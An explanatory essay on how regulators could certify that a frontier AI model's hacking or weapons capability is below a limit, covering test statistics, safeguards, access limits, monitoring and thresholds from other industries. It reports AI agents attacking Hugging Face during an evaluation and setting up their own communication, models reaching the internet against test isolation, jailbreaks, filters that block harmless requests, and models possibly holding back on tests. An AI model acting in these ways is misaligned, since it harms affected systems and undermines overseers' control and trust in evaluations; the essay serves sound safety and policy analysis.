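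According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which another AI model plays the user, because some risks appear only after several exchanges. The same is true of some capabilities, since a person who can correct a model's mistakes may get much further than a single-prompt test would suggest.

A certifier should ask whether each flaw in a test raises or lowers the score. If the test questions were in the model's training data, the score will probably be too high, which is likely to cause a false alarm. Bean and colleagues describe how a model that is bad at producing the data format a benchmark requires can seem incapable of many unrelated tasks. That could lead to a false clearance, so the certifier can read the failed attempts to look for formatting problems.

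Evaluators can also check whether different tests of the same ability agree, which Bean and colleagues call convergent validity. If M fails the practice networks but does well at finding flaws in real software, either the two tests measure different abilities or one of them is faulty. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the tests may use the same scaffold or leave out the same kind of attack.

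### Changes after the certificate

Steel also changes after it is certified. If a plate is 12 millimetres thick, needs to be at least 10, and loses 0.1 millimetres a year to rust, it will last 20 years. Repeated loads also make small cracks grow, which engineers call fatigue. Aircraft engineers assume that a crack just too small to find is already there, calculate how long it would take to become dangerous, and schedule inspections to catch it well before then. M's expiry date follows the same reasoning.

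Engineers have measured for decades how fast rust and cracks grow, but an AI system can change in an afternoon when someone adds a tool. Some models can also make their own tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. A certificate that lists M's tools is therefore incomplete if M can write programs, unless the evaluators also let it write them during the test.

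Further training raises a similar problem, because training a model for one purpose may improve it at others. M's certificate lapses when the version changes, but a full test after every small update could be slow and expensive. Suppose the developer instead reruns 100 of M's tasks after each update and orders a full test if M completes at least four. If M's recorded success rate is still 1 per cent, the rerun will lead to a full test about 2 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, it will do so about 74 per cent of the time. The developer can run this check after its own changes, but it may never hear about a customer's new scaffold.

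Copies of a model can also work together, a little like chemicals in a mixture. For similar chemicals, toxicologists often express each dose as a fraction of that chemical's limit and add the fractions. Three chemicals at half their limits add up to 1.5, which is above the combined limit of 1 even though each is acceptable alone.

Copies of a model working together can do much more than simple addition would suggest. Suppose a break-in has four steps and one copy has a 20 per cent chance of completing each, so its chance of completing all four is 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent. If forty copies each try the whole task separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6 per cent. If ten copies work on each step instead and pass on whatever works, the chance of completing all four steps rises to 63 per cent. This assumes that the copies can recognise a success and share it. The agents that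 attacked Hugging Face showed that models can set up their own communication.

Evaluators can test teams of copies directly, but the results will be harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University says that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. A certificate for a single copy should therefore explicitly exclude teams.

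### Gaps between the tested points

A toxicologist who has tested doses of 1 and 5 milligrams can usually assume that the effect of 3 milligrams lies between the two, although there are exceptions, such as some chemicals that act like hormones. Astra's scores with the standard software did not follow this pattern. It scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning and 38.6 per cent with medium reasoning, so a tester would have expected about 37 per cent at low effort, but it scored 17.5 per cent. ARC Prize does not explain the dip, and chance may have played a part. Low effort scored below the settings on either side of it, but an untested setting could just as well score above its neighbours.

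ARC Prize also noticed that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules, which it calls a "binary-like pattern". A curve fitted to the games a model hadn't understood would be little help in predicting how well it would play after working out the rules.

Performance can be just as uneven across tasks that look alike to people. Wu and colleagues show that if settings have nothing in common, finding the one where a system does worst takes about as many tests as measuring it in every setting. The same is true of finding the setting where it does best, which a certifier needs to know.

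M's certificate doesn't meet that standard. Suppose the 200 tasks cover ten types of network, with 20 tasks each. The upper bound on M's overall success rate is 3.1 per cent before any corrections, but even for a type where M failed all 20 tasks, the bound is 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent limit. With the same allowances for missed successes and elicitation, clearing every type would take 74 failures in a row on each, or 740 tasks in total, which the regulator's pool can supply. But people chose the ten types, and the networks that are easy for M may share a feature that nobody has thought to sort by.

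## What to do when the capability cannot be ruled out

M's evaluators could not clear it for every type of network, and nobody had measured how much it would improve with better elicitation. A certifier who can't state that a capability is below the limit has five main choices. Each replaces that claim with another, which also needs evidence.

| Choice | What someone still has to show |
|---|---|
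| Treat the system as above the limit | Attackers cannot get round the extra safeguards |
| Restrict who may use it, or for what | Dangerous users cannot get access |
| Certify inputs, such as training compute or tools | The inputs really do limit what the system can do |
| Issue a short certificate and monitor use | Monitors will notice misuse in time to stop it |
| Refuse | The developer can keep the system secure and use it safely in-house |

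### Treating the system as above the limit

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, although it had not concluded that the model needed them. Its policy required stricter protections for a model that reached a capability threshold, and also for one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

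The ASL-3 safeguards address the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and Anthropic pays people who find ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the model file from theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems. A thief would need more than nine days to copy a one-terabyte file at 10 megabits a second, which gives the company time to notice.

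A precautionary classification avoids an argument about capability that nobody can settle. Anthropic gave this reason for a related decision to write sabotage risk reports to a higher standard for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so its finding that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The respondents worked for the company selling the model, and nobody knows how often such a survey would miss a model that could automate this work.

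The developer still has to prove a negative, this time about its safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore them, and Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. As with a chemical test, interpreting that result requires knowing the detection limit. If 59 independent expert teams had tried and failed, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such teams would succeed. But one successful team can publish its method. Even if each team had only a 1 per cent chance of success, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 200 such teams succeeded.

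A developer that treats a model as having crossed one threshold must still judge whether it has crossed the next. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. It argued this partly on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had put that model below CB-2. But Anthropic had held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and that uncertainty carries over to Opus 5.5. In May, Anthropic had used a similar comparison for Opus 4.8, which it judged not to advance the frontier beyond its most capable model.

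This is reasonable for a single step, but small differences add up. If each new model could have a success rate 10 per cent higher than the last without evaluators noticing, the eighth model could have nearly twice the rate of the first (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Drug trials have the same problem, which statisticians call "biocreep", when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before. Evaluators can prevent it by comparing every model with the same reference.

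### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI went through the same stages with GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. In early August 2026 it announced that Astra's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model. OpenAI compared this with the precautions it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave Astra's possible Critical status and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for stronger safeguards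 at every stage of training.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

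OpenAI took precautions while it was still unsure whether its system was above the limit, as a certifier who presumes that it is would want. The doubt turned out to be justified, but one case can't show how often such precautions are necessary. A regulator could estimate that if developers published what they later found in each case where they couldn't rule out a capability.

The release depended on the safeguards, even though the model had reached the highest threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This result is useful, but it comes from testing against an attack the company had already studied, so it doesn't give a detection rate for new ones.

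### Restricting access or use

When access to a model is restricted, a weaker claim about its capability can be enough. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how to work back from an acceptable level of risk to a capability limit. Suppose a regulator would accept an average of one successful break-in a year, and expects 1,000 attackers to make 20 attempts each. The limit on the model's success rate is then one in 20,000, and showing that a model is below it would take about 60,000 failures in a row. If identity checks keep out 99 per cent of the attackers, only 200 attempts remain. The limit rises to one in 200, and showing that the model is below it takes 598 failures in a row. If the checks keep out only 95 per cent, 2,995 failures are needed.

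Developers already restrict access in this way. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8 and plans to give verified security professionals broader access to the new model. Biologists can apply to a separate programme if the safeguards hinder their work.

These restrictions also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some defensive work, and one of its vice-presidents said the measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Because malicious requests are rare, a filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 per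 cent of those but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would stop nine or ten malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Developers come under pressure to loosen a filter when it blocks harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A certifier should ask how many dangerous requests the filter caught before and after such a change.

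*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how tightly access would have to be restricted for a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the extra expected harm below $1 billion a year, effective exposure to the model would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of what unrestricted public access would allow. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the harm from AI is proportional to that total, this range alone puts the exposure limit anywhere between about 0.75 and 7.5 per cent. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions.

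Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing scheme is strict enough. Their list of what an auditor would need to know is more useful than the percentage. It includes how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often users evade monitoring, and how easily someone can take over or buy another person's access.

### Certifying the inputs

A certifier who can't measure a capability can sometimes limit the inputs that produce it, just as engineers choose a vessel too narrow for a chain reaction. Training compute is the easiest input to check, and the European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The EU uses that figure to decide which models need closer examination, but Koessler and colleagues argue that compute thresholds are suitable only for this kind of first filter,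 because compute is a very rough guide to risk.

A fixed cap also weakens with time, as Aguirre concedes. He cites a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency for image recognition. At that rate, a developer could match today's results in three years with about one-sixteenth of the compute. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, in which case the compute used to train the small model is far less than the total that went into it. A certifier should count the compute used for both models.

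Limits on tools are closer to the narrow vessel. M can't break into a hospital's computers if it has no network connection. But this only works if the isolation holds, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have run tests in which models reached the internet when they should not have.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed documents about dangerous biology before training. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text far better than models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A certificate based on training data would therefore also have to restrict what the model can look up.

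### A short certificate with monitoring

M's certificate lasted only six weeks under one set of assumptions. Monitoring can make a short certificate safer, because it limits how often an attacker can try. In the earlier example of an attacker with 100 attempts and a 1 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success was 63 per cent. If monitors catch half of the failed attempts and close the account each time, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is only about 2 per cent:

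0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

If monitoring catches only a tenth of failed attempts, an attacker's chance of success is about 9 per cent. Even with the better monitoring, an attacker who can open ten accounts has an 18 per cent chance, so monitoring depends heavily on identity checks.

The calculation also assumes that the first success is what matters. If one success would be catastrophic, as with a dangerous virus, finding out afterwards is of little use, so the developer needs controls that act beforehand. Anthropic's new filter for coding agents is one such control. It screens actions before the agent carries them out.

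A certifier who chooses this option should write down in advance what would end the certificate early, such as one confirmed break-in or a new scaffold that doubles the model's score. Otherwise the developer will have to decide whether the evidence is bad enough to withdraw a product while customers are paying for it. This option is not available for models that people can download.

### Refusing

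Refusal is the normal result when a food manufacturer or a uranium plant can't show that it is within the limit. It is the only one of the five choices that doesn't depend on customers' behaviour, but it does depend on the developer's, because an unreleased model can still do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which a refusal covering only sales would not have prevented.

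Refusal also deprives society of whatever good the system would have done. OpenAI argues that cyber-capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access but a weaker one for general release, because many organisations take months to repair a flaw after learning about it.

Developers add that if one company holds back, a less careful rival will take its place. Anthropic once promised in its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A lone pause might achieve little, but the new condition lets the company continue when competition is closest, which is also when it will be most tempted to accept weak evidence. Outsiders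 would also find it hard to check whether a lead was significant. A regulator can remove much of this problem within its own territory by applying the same grounds for refusal to every developer.

The same version dropped cyber capabilities from the policy's categories, according to Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic still tests for them and applies safeguards, but no threshold in the policy requires it to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but anyone comparing its findings from before and after a revision needs to check whether the model was measured against the same threshold.

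### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to define levels of risk, decide whether each is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. The code mentions tests with too little elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
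- The safeguards may fail, because people get round them or switch them off.

M's certificate addressed the first with its expiry date and part of the second with its factor for elicitation. It did not address the third because it relied on no safeguards. The reference to past accuracy is the most interesting part because it amounts to the bias and bias uncertainty that nuclear engineers calculate from old experiments.

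The code requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk, though, and gives no number or method for finding one. That is understandable, since little data exists and a single number would probably be wrong for most capabilities. But two developers with the same evidence could choose different margins and both claim to comply. The EU's AI Office could at least ask each developer to publish its margin as a number and list the measurements behind it, so that others could dispute them.

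### Thresholds from other industries

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers must show that their products are safe enough, and outside bodies inspect them repeatedly. AI companies mainly govern themselves, and their thresholds and responses are only loosely defined. The difference is now smaller in Europe, but even under the EU's code developers set their own levels.

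Koessler and colleagues give two numerical examples from such industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

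Two limits would suit AI better than one, because "cannot rule out" is often an intermediate result. With limits of 2 and 20 per cent instead of a single limit of 10 per cent, M would fall between the two limits whether the elicitation factor was 2 or 3. The developer would then have to add every safeguard of reasonable cost. Critics find "reasonable" vague, and a developer would have an incentive to exaggerate costs.

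Koessler and colleagues don't think anyone can yet estimate AI risks well enough to base decisions directly on the estimates. They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the thresholds. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Anterola and colleagues went further and proposed common minimum thresholds for all companies. They found the evidence on biology too thin to set a numerical threshold. For AI research, they proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress, which evaluators could notice only after it had begun. Their most concrete proposal was for hacking. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete a 32-step attack on a practice company network, using 100 million tokens and with the number of attempts fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 had completed the attack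 in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. With the method they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement, but this hardly matters because a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck. The larger problem is that a capable model can fail every attempt. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, and under this rule the safeguards would then not apply to it. The paper also lists success rates below 5 per cent for models that failed all ten or all 15 attempts, although those results alone support upper bounds of only 26 and 18 per cent. Presuming that a model is above the limit until tests show otherwise would fix this. Clearing a model at a 10 per cent limit would then take 29 failures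 in a row.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give reasons for caution about borrowing methods from other fields. They worry that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories to explain why a system will behave as it should. They also point out that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that the methods used for everyday systems don't scale up to that level.

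For example, by the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a failure rate is below aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight-hour would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, so engineers have to rely mostly on what they know about how the aircraft works. If an AI regulator copied the number without comparable knowledge of AI systems, nobody could show that a system met the limit.

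### Who checks the claim

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a common minimum standard. Auditors could therefore confirm that a developer had kept its promises without asking whether those promises were strict enough.

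Some outside testing is voluntary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested the model before release. This is better than relying only on the developer's staff, but the developer still decides who can test the model and what they see.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and she finds companies' claims too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for new evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each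 other's safety methods, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to companies.

Her objection applies less to a claim like M's, because an auditor can count the attempts, read the records and repeat the elicitation, even if the factor for elicitation remains a judgement. It applies fully to the assumption that M was not holding back, and to any claim about what an AI system would do if it acted on its own. Until there is a test for those claims with a known detection rate, an auditor's signature would add little to the developer's, and a certifier should treat the system as above the limit.
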